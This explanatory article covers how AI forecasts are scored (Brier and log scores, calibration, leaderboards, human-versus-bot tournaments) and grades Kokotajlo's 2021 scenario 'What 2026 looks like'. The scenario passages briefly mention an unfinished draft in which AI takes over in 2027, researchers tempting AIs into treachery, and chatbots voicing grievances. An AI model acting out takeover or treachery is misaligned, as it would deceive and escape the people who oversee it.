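# Track records of AI forecasters: competitions, surveys and early scenarios

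## How forecasts about AI are scored

People have tried to predict the progress of artificial intelligence (AI) for about as long as the field has existed. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues observe that most of the older predictions were informal and had vague targets, and that nobody tracked how they turned out. Forecasting platforms now collect probabilities on dated questions about AI, research groups run tournaments and surveys, and a few writers have published scenarios of the coming years with dated events. Enough of those dates have passed to judge how well the forecasters did.

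The evidence is each forecaster's track record, meaning their past predictions that now have a known outcome, including the wrong ones. Some forecasters are superforecasters, who earned the label by being among the most accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Others are domain experts, such as machine-learning researchers, whom organisers choose for their knowledge of the field regardless of their forecasting record. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should count for more on advanced AI. Company leaders and commentators also make forecasts, and language models now compete with people on some leaderboards.

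### What makes a prediction gradable

Nobody can grade the forecast "AI will soon program as well as people do" because it specifies no date, no test and no one to decide the outcome. A gradable version might be "By 31 December 2027 an AI system will score at least 90% on benchmark X, according to the leaderboard that X's maintainers publish." The resolution of such a question is the decision, based on its stated criteria, about how it turned out.

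Benchmarks are fixed sets of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Many AI forecasts use them because they produce a number, but they become less useful as scores approach the top. Researchers introduced MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, in 2020 as a hard test. By 2023 GPT-4 scored close to human experts on it, and later models had similar scores near the maximum. Sarma and colleagues point out that developers often report scores from non-standard prompting, and that outside testers often get substantially lower ones. A careful forecasting question therefore specifies the source of the score.

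METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure called the time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. A two-hour horizon at 50% means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The same system has a shorter horizon at 80%, so forecasters have to state the success rate.

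Many people want a timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive, usually given as a probability distribution. But it is hard to judge clearly whether AGI has been reached, so a forecasting platform has to substitute a more concrete, narrower target. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates on prediction markets earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions, since narrower targets are easier to hit.

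Judges also make mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions repeated mistaken or controversial resolutions on the betting platform Polymarket, and an error rate of 1–5% in one project that resolved questions automatically.

A question of the form "will this happen by 2030?" can resolve early only as a yes. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, one of the main forecasting platforms, uses the example of a new human landing on the Moon before 2030. A landing would settle the question at once, but the question can't resolve as a no until the deadline. Anyone who grades a list of "by 2030" predictions in 2026 and counts only the settled ones will find only hits among the events the forecaster expected, because any misses are still unresolved. Metaculus corrects for this by averaging scores over the question's whole planned life, with zeros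 for the time after an early resolution.

### The Brier score, the log score and calibration

A scoring rule is strictly proper when a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating what she believes. The obvious rule, which awards whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that happened, is not strictly proper. Metaculus illustrates this with a die. A forecaster who knows that a fair die has a 1 in 6 chance of showing a six averages 0.72 under this rule if she states 17%, but 0.80 if she states 5%, so she gains by misreporting. Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces them to papers by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952.

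For a yes/no question, let p be the stated probability of yes, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

- Brier score = (p − o)². Lower is better. A perfect forecast gets 0, a perfectly wrong one gets 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.
- Log score = ln(p) if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not. Higher is better. A perfect forecast gets 0 and there is no floor: a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

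A forecaster's overall score is her average across many questions. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat confident forecasts that turn out wrong. Under the log score, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong.

Bickel's *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007) shows that the two rules always rank forecasters in the same order on a single yes/no question. Over several questions, the rankings can differ. In an invented example, two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer five questions about whether AI systems will pass certain tests this year, and four of the events happen.

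| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for the four events that happened | 99% each | 60% each |
| Forecast for the event that did not happen | 99% | 70% |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.196 | 0.226 |
| Average log score (higher is better) | −0.93 | −0.65 |

Ana's four hits barely affect her scores. Her miss has a Brier penalty of (0.99 − 0)² = 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but averaged over five questions it still leaves her ahead of Ben. The log score for the same miss is ln(0.01) = −4.6, which puts her well behind him. Had she said 99.9% throughout, her average Brier score would have risen only to 0.200, but her average log score would have fallen to −1.38.

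Forecasters can rank differently under different scoring rules. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten forecasters on the same 21 questions about world events. One came third by Brier score but last by log score, because of confident misses. Bickel found almost identical rankings under the two rules (a rank correlation of 0.991) among 1,030 students who put probabilities on multiple-choice answers over five years of a Stanford exam. But the exam used log scoring, which presumably kept students away from 0% and 100%. The choice of rule seems to matter most when there are few questions and forecasters give extreme probabilities, as is often the case in records on AI.

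Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events to which she gives 70% do happen. To measure this, one sorts the forecasts into bins. Say bin k holds N_k of the N forecasts, with stated probability q_k, and a fraction f_k of its events happened. Then

calibration error = (1/N) Σ N_k (q_k − f_k)².

This is one part of the Brier score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the full breakdown, which in lower-is-better form is

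Brier score = f(1 − f) − (1/N) Σ N_k (f_k − f)² + calibration error,

where f is the share of all the events that happened. The term f(1 − f) is uncertainty that the forecaster can do nothing about. The middle term is credit for sorting events into bins with different outcomes. Ana put everything in one bin, so she gets no such credit: her 0.196 is 0.16 of unavoidable uncertainty plus 0.036 for saying 99% when the frequency was 80%.

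A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question on whether each will become pope. A forecaster who answers 1% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between the cardinals. One who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated but much more useful. In this example, the second forecaster also has the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

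### Why scores from different question sets do not compare

A raw Brier score depends heavily on the questions. If an event has probability b, a forecaster who knows only b expects a score of b(1 − b). In MacKay's example of forecasting rain, the score to beat is 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten. A forecaster in the dry place can therefore look much better than one in the wet place without being more skilled. AI questions also range from near-certainties, such as whether some company will release a new model this year, to toss-ups.

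The scale can differ too. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so always saying 50% on yes/no questions earns 0.5 instead of 0.25. The main score on ForecastBench, a leaderboard for language models and people, is now the "Brier Index", which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Higher is better on that scale, and always saying 50% earns 50%.

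Forecasters often choose their own questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p), and who wants to keep it low, should skip every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. If her average is 0.16, she should skip any question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the exact probability.

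One remedy is to compare the forecaster with a baseline, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a skilled forecaster should beat. The usual skill score is 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score), so a score above zero means the forecaster beat the baseline. Ana scores 22% against a baseline of always saying 50%, but −23% against someone who said 80% every time. The second comparison is unfair, since nobody knew beforehand that four events in five would happen, but it shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Many quantities in AI have been climbing for years, so "the trend continues" is usually a much harder baseline to beat than a coin flip. MacKay doubts that skill scores fully solve the problem, because rescaling by the baseline also rescales the differences that come from skill. He concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores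 from different tournaments.

The other remedy is to compare forecasters only with people who answered the same questions. Metaculus does this with its Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. If Ana and Ben were the only entrants, Ben would average +28 and Ana −28. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero. A hard question lowers everyone's log score, so its difficulty cancels out. The Peer score still depends on who else entered, so +28 against casual users is a lesser feat than +28 against superforecasters.

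Some contests instead use the difference between a forecaster's Brier score and that of the crowd's combined forecast, which is usually harder to beat than the typical member of the crowd. For example, the average of Ana's and Ben's probabilities scores 0.176, which is better than either of their individual scores.

When forecasters share only some questions, statisticians can estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores for it. ForecastBench takes the raw Brier score, subtracts the question's estimated difficulty and adds back the average difficulty. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe this as a way to compare forecasters who answered entirely different questions, but concede that confidence in the ranking falls as the overlap shrinks. If two forecasters share no questions, the comparison depends on other forecasters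 whose answers link the two sets of questions.

### Three kinds of record

Everything so far applies to forecasts that give probabilities on set questions. These are the easiest forecasts to score, but they are not the most common kind in public argument about AI.

Many forecasts are point estimates, such as a benchmark score next June, the cost of a training run, or the year of some milestone. The grader measures the error, in percentage points or months or as a ratio, and compares it with the error of a baseline. A ratio can also express speed, as with the "pace multiplier" for the scenario AI 2027, which divides the speed of real progress by the predicted speed. A single number leaves out the forecaster's confidence. It can also be ambiguous. A forecaster who expects a milestone soon but allows for long delays may have a most likely year well before her median year, and "2028" could mean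 either. If forecasters add ranges, a grader can check whether, say, 80% of their 80% ranges contain the outcome. If they give a full probability distribution, the grader can compute a log score from the density they placed at the true value.

Scenario forecasts are dated stories of how events may unfold. They can describe breaks from trend, and interactions between companies, governments and technology, that a list of separate questions would miss. A grader has to split the story into claims and mark each right or wrong, usually without probabilities from the writer.

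Marking forecasts only as right or wrong ignores how confident the forecaster was. Ana and Ben were both above 50% on all five questions, so each gets four out of five, even though their probabilities differed. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't would get full marks, but their Brier score would be 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. Right-or-wrong marking also makes calibration impossible to compute, and it counts a claim the writer thought nearly certain the same as a detail added for colour.

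The marks also provide little information about how hard the claims were to predict. Getting 70% right is impressive if most informed readers would have predicted otherwise, but not if the claims mostly continued existing trends, so a grader needs some record of what others expected at the time. Even a good scenario is unlikely to come true as a whole. Ten independent claims with an 80% chance each have about an 11% chance of all being right. Claims in a scenario are rarely independent, however, because later events depend on earlier ones, and a single mistake about the first year can cause a series of later misses.

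## What rankings in forecasting competitions measure

People who publish AI forecasts often cite their competition results as a reason to take the forecasts seriously. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 blog post *Introducing AI 2027* describes Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, as "a superforecaster who is ranked first on RAND's Forecasting initiative". Lifland did hold first place, but most of the competition was about geopolitics and technology policy, and its ranking rewards several things besides accuracy.

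### The RAND leaderboard and the Samotsvety team

The competition began as Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It then moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and finally became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has closed. RAND counts 3,433 forecasters and 298 scored questions over seven seasons. Anyone could apply to join. Staff based the questions on what policymakers and RAND's researchers wanted to know, according to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

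AI was one of more than thirty topics. The leader on RAND's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard in autumn 2024 had answered 21 questions, so the topic had at least that many, or about 5% of the 409 questions RAND published in all. Lifland was not in the top 20 on that leaderboard, but this is weak evidence about his skill, because 12 of the 20 had answered only one question and he may have answered few or none.

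His overall place comes from questions on other subjects. RAND lists his score on each question of the 2021 season, and the 20 that resolved last were on topics such as seats on China's Politburo Standing Committee, US trade with China, Covid vaccination in India, and Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm. None was about what AI systems would be able to do. The closest was whether the United States would have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2022.

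Lifland also competed in a team, Samotsvety, with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives a winning score of −0.912 for 2020, against −0.062 for the second-best team (lower is better). In 2021 the team scored −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for a group of "Pro Forecasters". It also came first in 2022, when its members took part less. In September 2022 Samotsvety members held the top four places in the all-time individual ranking, and Lifland was still first in February 2024.

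These placings can change long after a season ends, because some questions take years to resolve. An earlier version of Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gave the 2021 result as −2.43 against −1.039. Late resolutions may also explain why the current version lists the three members as fifth, sixth and seventh in 2020 but also lists Lifland as first for that season.

The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Samotsvety quotes on its home page, described the team as "around twice as good as the next-best team" by relative Brier score. That ratio doesn't mean much, because zero on this scale is the median forecaster's performance, so the ratio depends on how close the runner-up was to the median. For 2020, the same calculation would make Samotsvety about 15 times as good as the second-best team.

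### How the leaderboard adds up

RAND ranked people by the relative Brier score, as does Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of the project behind the superforecasters. Both use the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, write out the formula. For a question that is open for T days,

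relative Brier score = (1/T) Σ (forecaster's Brier score on day t − median Brier score on day t),

where the sum covers only the days on which the forecaster had a forecast in place. A forecast stands until she changes it. Her place on the leaderboard depends on the total over all questions, and a question she skips adds zero.

Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, the median forecaster says 60% throughout, and the event happens. The median Brier score is 2 × (1 − 0.6)² = 0.32. If Ana, the invented forecaster from earlier, says 80% from the first day, her Brier score is 0.08 and her relative score is −0.24. If she starts on day 51 instead, her relative score is only −0.12. Early entry also doubles her penalty if the event doesn't happen, from +0.28 for starting on day 51 to +0.56 for starting on day one.

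Schuler and colleagues think an early miss should be penalized less than a late one, because an early forecaster has less information. Their alternative scoring rule weights errors more heavily as a question's resolution approaches, and gives the worst possible score for every day without a forecast. This would stop forecasters from gaining by waiting, but it would also make their leaderboard rank depend even more on how many questions they have time for.

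When a site ranks forecasters by total score, the number of questions each one answers matters a great deal. For example, Metaculus ran a tournament for forecasting programs, or "bots", in spring 2026 and ranked them by the sum of their Peer scores. Two bots in *FutureEval Spring Results* had nearly identical averages per question, but their ranks differed because one answered more questions. The bot that averaged 18.25 points answered about 290 questions and came second, while the bot that averaged 18.26 answered about 228 and came fifth. Metaculus has a good reason to use sums, since a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. But sums also allow a forecaster who is slightly better than the crowd on 200 questions to outrank one who is much better on 20.

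The relative score removes the incentive that Sempere and Lawsen found to skip questions with middling probabilities, because these are worth answering if the forecaster expects to beat the median. It instead gives her a reason to skip questions where the crowd is probably right, since she can gain nothing there. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* states that skipping carries no penalty. RAND also let people quit a question partway through and receive no further score on it, whereas Good Judgment Open does not allow withdrawal.

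A few questions can dominate a forecaster's total. On RAND's AI leaderboard, where lower scores are better, a person who answered one question was third with −0.76, ahead of someone who answered 19 and scored −0.39. Another forecaster lost 1.646 points on whether the United States would strike Iran before August 2025, while RAND shows changes of at most about 0.12 on the questions next to it. A loss that large requires an average forecast below 10% when the median forecaster was above 50%, and it would have cancelled Samotsvety's winning total for 2020.

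Lifland's record is also somewhat uneven. On the 20 questions from 2021 described above, he did better than the median on 13 and worse on 7, for a total of −1.43. Four questions account for −1.15 of that. The largest gain, −0.43, was on whether the Chinese politician Chen Min'er would be on the Politburo Standing Committee at the end of 2022.

On Good Judgment Open, Lifland's average Brier score was 0.23, which is 24% lower than the median of 0.301 on the same questions. That is a good result, but eight of the eleven teammates for whom Samotsvety lists the same comparison beat their medians by more. They chose different questions, so this doesn't prove that they are better forecasters, but it suggests that first place at RAND reflects persistence and wide coverage as well as accuracy per question.

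### The Good Judgment superforecasters

The word "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of questions. The questions were mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away, not about AI. The organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so entrants could not build up a good score on near-certainties.

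The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Good Judgment's *The first championship season* puts its lead over the control group at more than 50%, and IARPA kept only this team for the last two years. Each year, the project moved the most accurate 2% or so of its volunteers into elite teams and called them superforecasters. The company that grew out of the project still awards the title, but now also asks for helpful comments and collegiality. Several members of Samotsvety hold the title, but the team's page doesn't list Lifland among those who do. Astral Codex Ten therefore seems to use the word more loosely, for someone with top results in forecasting tournaments.

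The superforecasters are the best evidence that success in these competitions is not mainly luck. If it were, the top 2% of forecasters in one year would be about average in the next. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that they stayed highly accurate for two more years. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* puts the correlation between a forecaster's results in successive years at about 0.65, and reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. With that correlation, someone two standard deviations above average this year should be about 1.3 above it next year. So a top result usually overstates the forecaster's skill, though much of the advantage does come from skill.

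Part of the persistence probably comes from superforecasters working in teams with other strong forecasters after they were selected. Mellers and colleagues list this richer environment among the causes of the superforecasters' success. But the skill does carry over between formats. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) uses three seasons of data in which some people traded on prediction markets while others stated probabilities directly. The two methods were equally good at identifying people who would do well in an elite group that stated probabilities.

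The evidence that top generalists beat domain experts is weaker than its reputation suggests. Tetlock's earlier study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that specialists did hardly better in their own field than experts from other fields. This is evidence against specialist knowledge as a guide to accuracy, but the study included no superforecasters. Good Judgment's *The Superforecasters’ Track Record* makes the direct comparison and claims that superforecasters have an advantage of about 30% over intelligence analysts.

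In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Samotsvety's Misha Yagudin traced the 30% figure to a study that compared the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market among intelligence analysts. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, so at least part of the 30% came from the method of combining forecasts. The analysts were forecasting geopolitics, and expertise may be more or less useful for forecasting AI. In the later Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions about AI.

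### How many questions separate two good forecasters

The best forecasting programs are now about level with strong human forecasters. In the summer 2026 round of FutureEval, the Metaculus tournament for bots, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer round. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another leaderboard. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*, objecting that some of the questions can be answered from sports or climate databases and that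 the programs may be copying market prices. *The copier line* gives some support to the second objection, finding that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they saw. In the spring Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions, people came first and second and a program came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

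The 0.26-point lead in FutureEval has a p-value of 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time. A forecaster would gain about 0.26 points in Peer score by giving the true outcome a probability of 50.13% instead of 50%.

The spring round makes it possible to estimate how many questions a clear result would need. The two teams shared 99 questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the bots' average score against the professionals ran from −4.87 to 2.37. This implies a standard deviation of about 18 points in the difference on a single question. If s is that standard deviation and d is the true average gap, then the number of independent questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

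n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)².

| True gap (points per question) | Equivalent to giving the outcome this instead of 50% | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.3% | 26 |
| 5 | 52.6% | about 100 |
| 1.25 (spring 2026 lead) | 50.6% | about 1,650 |
| 0.26 (summer 2026 lead) | 50.1% | about 38,000 |

Halving the gap between two forecasters quadruples the number of questions needed to confirm it. At 99 shared questions a round and three rounds a year, FutureEval would need well over a century to confirm a lead of 0.26 points. It would probably take even longer, because the summer p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in the spring.

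An ordinary-sized tournament can therefore separate very good forecasters from mediocre ones, but usually can't put the very good ones in order. FutureEval ranked its bots on 297 questions in the spring, about as many as the 298 RAND scored in seven seasons. The top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, and Metaculus could not clearly separate any of them from the rest. The table doesn't apply exactly to RAND, which uses a different scoring rule, but most of RAND's forecasters answered only some of the questions, which makes close rankings even less certain.

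A large field also makes it likely that someone will score very well by luck. If 3,433 equally skilled people entered a contest and their luck was independent, the winner would typically finish about 3.6 standard errors above the average. That result would be very strong evidence of skill for one forecaster chosen in advance, but here it would be pure luck. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a similar warning about its own individual rankings, which involve far fewer competitors.

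A later season is a better test because luck from the earlier one doesn't carry over. Samotsvety led in 2020, 2021 and 2022, which is hard to explain by luck alone, even allowing for the rewards for volume and early entry. That repeated success makes Lifland's first place stronger evidence of skill, though the questions were mostly about policy and usually resolved within a year or two.

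## "What 2026 Looks Like": a 2021 scenario graded

Astral Codex Ten gives a reason besides Lifland's ranking to take AI 2027 seriously. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in 2021 about the years up to 2026, and much of it came true. Unlike most of the questions on RAND's leaderboard, the scenario is about AI itself. But Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so a grader first has to decide what he predicted.

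### The essay and its method

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, while he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. The best-known language model at the time was GPT-3, which could continue a piece of text but couldn't really hold a conversation. ChatGPT came out almost sixteen months after the post.

He wrote the essay for a workshop he ran. His announcement, *Vignettes workshop* (2021), asked participants to write plausible future histories, criticise the implausible parts of each other's drafts, and revise. The research group AI Impacts collected the results. One stated purpose of its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) is to check that abstract views about the future of AI have plausible concrete versions.

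Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He aimed for a story realistic enough that he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible. He admitted making up many details and keeping some that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything better. He expected real events to diverge from the story quickly, and asked critics who would hold that against him to produce a more accurate scenario, in similar detail, that they had written in 2021.

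His main claims were:

- 2022: The big AI companies have models that handle images as well as text, and GPT-3 is obsolete. People pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic. Programmers build the first "bureaucracies", his word for systems in which several calls to a model divide up a task.
- 2023: The largest models have about half a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Revenue covers that cost within a year or so. The hype is "insane", but most of the new apps don't work yet.
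- 2024: Nobody trains anything substantially bigger, and the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The hype fades, new factories ease the chip shortage, and the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Models write notes to themselves as they work but get distracted. AI-powered propaganda is widespread.
- 2025: AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Developers make models run for longer before they answer, instead of making them bigger.
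- 2026: AI assistants finally do useful paid work, using the technology developed for Diplomacy, and play video games with their users. There is a new chip shortage and a stock market boom, but world GDP growth has not accelerated. AI-driven censorship and propaganda have divided the internet into four political territories. Chatbots talk at length about their feelings and desires.

The story stops there. In a comment after ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that his median timeline in 2021 had been about 2029. He wanted this on record because he thought many readers with timelines of more than 20 years had found the story plausible without noticing where it was heading.

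### Thirty-five claims, graded in an hour

In February 2025, Jonny Spicer graded the scenario's first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. He noted anything in the text that he could reasonably state as a meaningful prediction and added the year, so "The hype is building" became "In 2022, the hype is building".

He gave each claim 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. He also rated its difficulty from 1 to 5:

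1. common knowledge at the time
2. what most experts expected
3. speculative, but in line with existing trends
4. ahead of the trend, or unusually specific
5. far-sighted, with no trend to extrapolate

The rubric comes from an Arb Research study in which Leech and Yagudin graded the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Claims | Share fully right |
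|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

The bottom row differs from Spicer's, which has 19 right, 8 partly right and 6 wrong. Those add up to 33, but he gives the total as 35. He says he first recorded 33 predictions and had missed two, so he may have updated the yearly rows but not the totals. His average correctness score of 1.43 out of 2 also doesn't match the table, which gives 1.34.

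Accuracy falls from year to year, as expected in a scenario where each year builds on the last. But with only nine claims for 2022 and sixteen for 2024, chance alone could easily produce a drop of that size.

Spicer spent about an hour on the marks, compared with about eight person-weeks for Arb's study. He relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search, and changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, who was then working with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. Lifland did not review every claim carefully and does not endorse all the scores.

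Another grader could easily have reached a different result. Spicer counted the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the three most impressive. But Clara Collier, interviewing Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), listed it among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models that year. Kokotajlo agreed. Spicer also thought the claim about fading hype and slowing user growth was one of the two worst, while a commenter on his post found it "completely on the money".

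The number of claims also depends partly on how the grader divides the text. Kokotajlo put the size, cost, duration and chip consumption of the largest 2023 models into a single sentence. If two of those four details were right, a grader who split them up would record two hits and two misses, while one who kept them together might record a single near miss. Counts by language models vary too. In Spicer's earlier experiment, *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same newspaper article by Asimov, depending on the run.

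For the 2021 essay, Spicer tested whether OpenAI's o3-mini could take over the work. The model extracted 29 predictions, and he accepted 23 as valid, including two he had overlooked. One of the two, which Kokotajlo had introduced with "I predict", was that the chatbot market would grow faster than the 30% a year in a published projection. But the model also merged separate claims, skipped several passages, and invented a 2030 deadline for a statement about China and Taiwan.

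The model did worse at grading the claims. Its knowledge ended in October 2023 and it had no web search, so Spicer tested it only on the claims for 2022 and 2023. Its correctness grades differed from his by an average of 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 2. A grader who gave full marks to all 19 claims in his table for those years would have differed from him by only 0.47. The model also graded the prediction it had dated to 2030, as if the outcome were already known. Spicer still found its reasoning generally compelling and thought many of the disagreements came from facts it could have looked up with a search.

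### Hits and misses up to 2024

The most impressive part of the essay is the order in which AI capabilities arrive. In Kokotajlo's scenario, models first predict text, then chat, then write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then act as agents, alone or in groups. Researchers now call these notes "chain of thought". He told Collier that he had just kept asking what the obvious next step was, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

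Another good prediction was that revenue would cover training costs by 2023. Collier notes that OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $2 billion by the end of 2023, compared with training costs of more than $100 million. This comparison leaves out the company's other costs, so it doesn't show that OpenAI made a profit.

The figure of 5 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest training run of 2024 was also reasonably accurate. As evidence, Spicer first cited a model that used only 3.5 × 10²⁴, about a fourteenth of that figure. A commenter suggested xAI's Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵, and Spicer agreed that this was a much better source.

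Kokotajlo's forecast about chips was less accurate. He expected a wave of new factories to end the shortage by 2024. Spicer counted seven that opened between 2022 and 2024. Three of them seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, but none could make the most advanced ones. Collier added that the shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory. She suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo accepted that he had been wrong about factories, but called the general tendency a myth.

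Kokotajlo's date for the export controls is a less clear-cut miss. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but he mentions controls only in his section on 2024. He wrote there that the two countries were "in a full-on chip battle now", which was true in 2024. The claim is wrong only if he meant that the battle would begin that year.

His largest error was about propaganda. In the essay, Russia and others flood social media with AI-written posts, political campaigns train models to shift opinion, and chatbots nudge their users towards approved beliefs. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this". He thought some of it had happened, but much less than he had feared. Later in the interview he was less sure. The people who run bot networks don't publish their results, so the effect might be anywhere from negligible to as large as he had predicted. A grader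 who marks this claim wrong is therefore relying partly on a lack of visible evidence.

The same passage contains a smaller political error. Kokotajlo refers to "Harris' election", but Kamala Harris lost the 2024 presidential election.

### The claims for 2025 and 2026

Spicer's grades stop at 2024. The table below grades ten of the later claims on the same three-way scale, using evidence up to December 2026. These ten are only a selection, so their grades don't give an overall score comparable to Spicer's.

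| Claim | Year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Developers improve models by letting them run longer before they answer | 2025 | Right |
| AI reaches expert level at Diplomacy | 2025 | Partly right: it came close in 2022 |
| Researchers tempt AIs into treachery and get confusing results | 2025 | Right |
| An AI writes most of a highly rated LessWrong post | 2025 | Probably wrong: Kokotajlo and Collier knew of no case |
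| AI assistants do useful paid work | 2026 | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | 2026 | Right, but too low |
| AI companions that play video games become a popular product | 2026 | Wrong |
| A new chip shortage begins | 2026 | Partly right: the old one had not ended |
| AI censorship and propaganda split the internet into four territories | 2026 | Wrong |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings and grievances | 2026 | Partly right |

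Kokotajlo was right that capable agents would arrive in 2025 and 2026, but wrong about how developers would build them. He expected companies to train language models on Diplomacy and other games, but they trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. Meta's Diplomacy program, Cicero, appeared in 2022 and played no part in developing these agents. Kokotajlo also thinks Cicero had an unfair advantage because its opponents didn't know it was a program and might have tricked it if they had known.

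He now attributes his mistake about video games to not having done the calculations. Most games are visual and many run in real time, so a model has to process a lot of image data, which is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue. General skill at games also still seems some way off. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that AI would be able to beat any game on the Steam store by the following year.

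The internet did become more politically divided in some places, with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and the growth of Truth Social and Bluesky. Kokotajlo had imagined a much more thorough split, driven by AI, including a "Christian Coalition" with its own email client, social network and payment processor. He now accepts that the new platforms didn't need a push from technology, and Collier thinks AI has changed the information environment far less than many people predicted in 2021.

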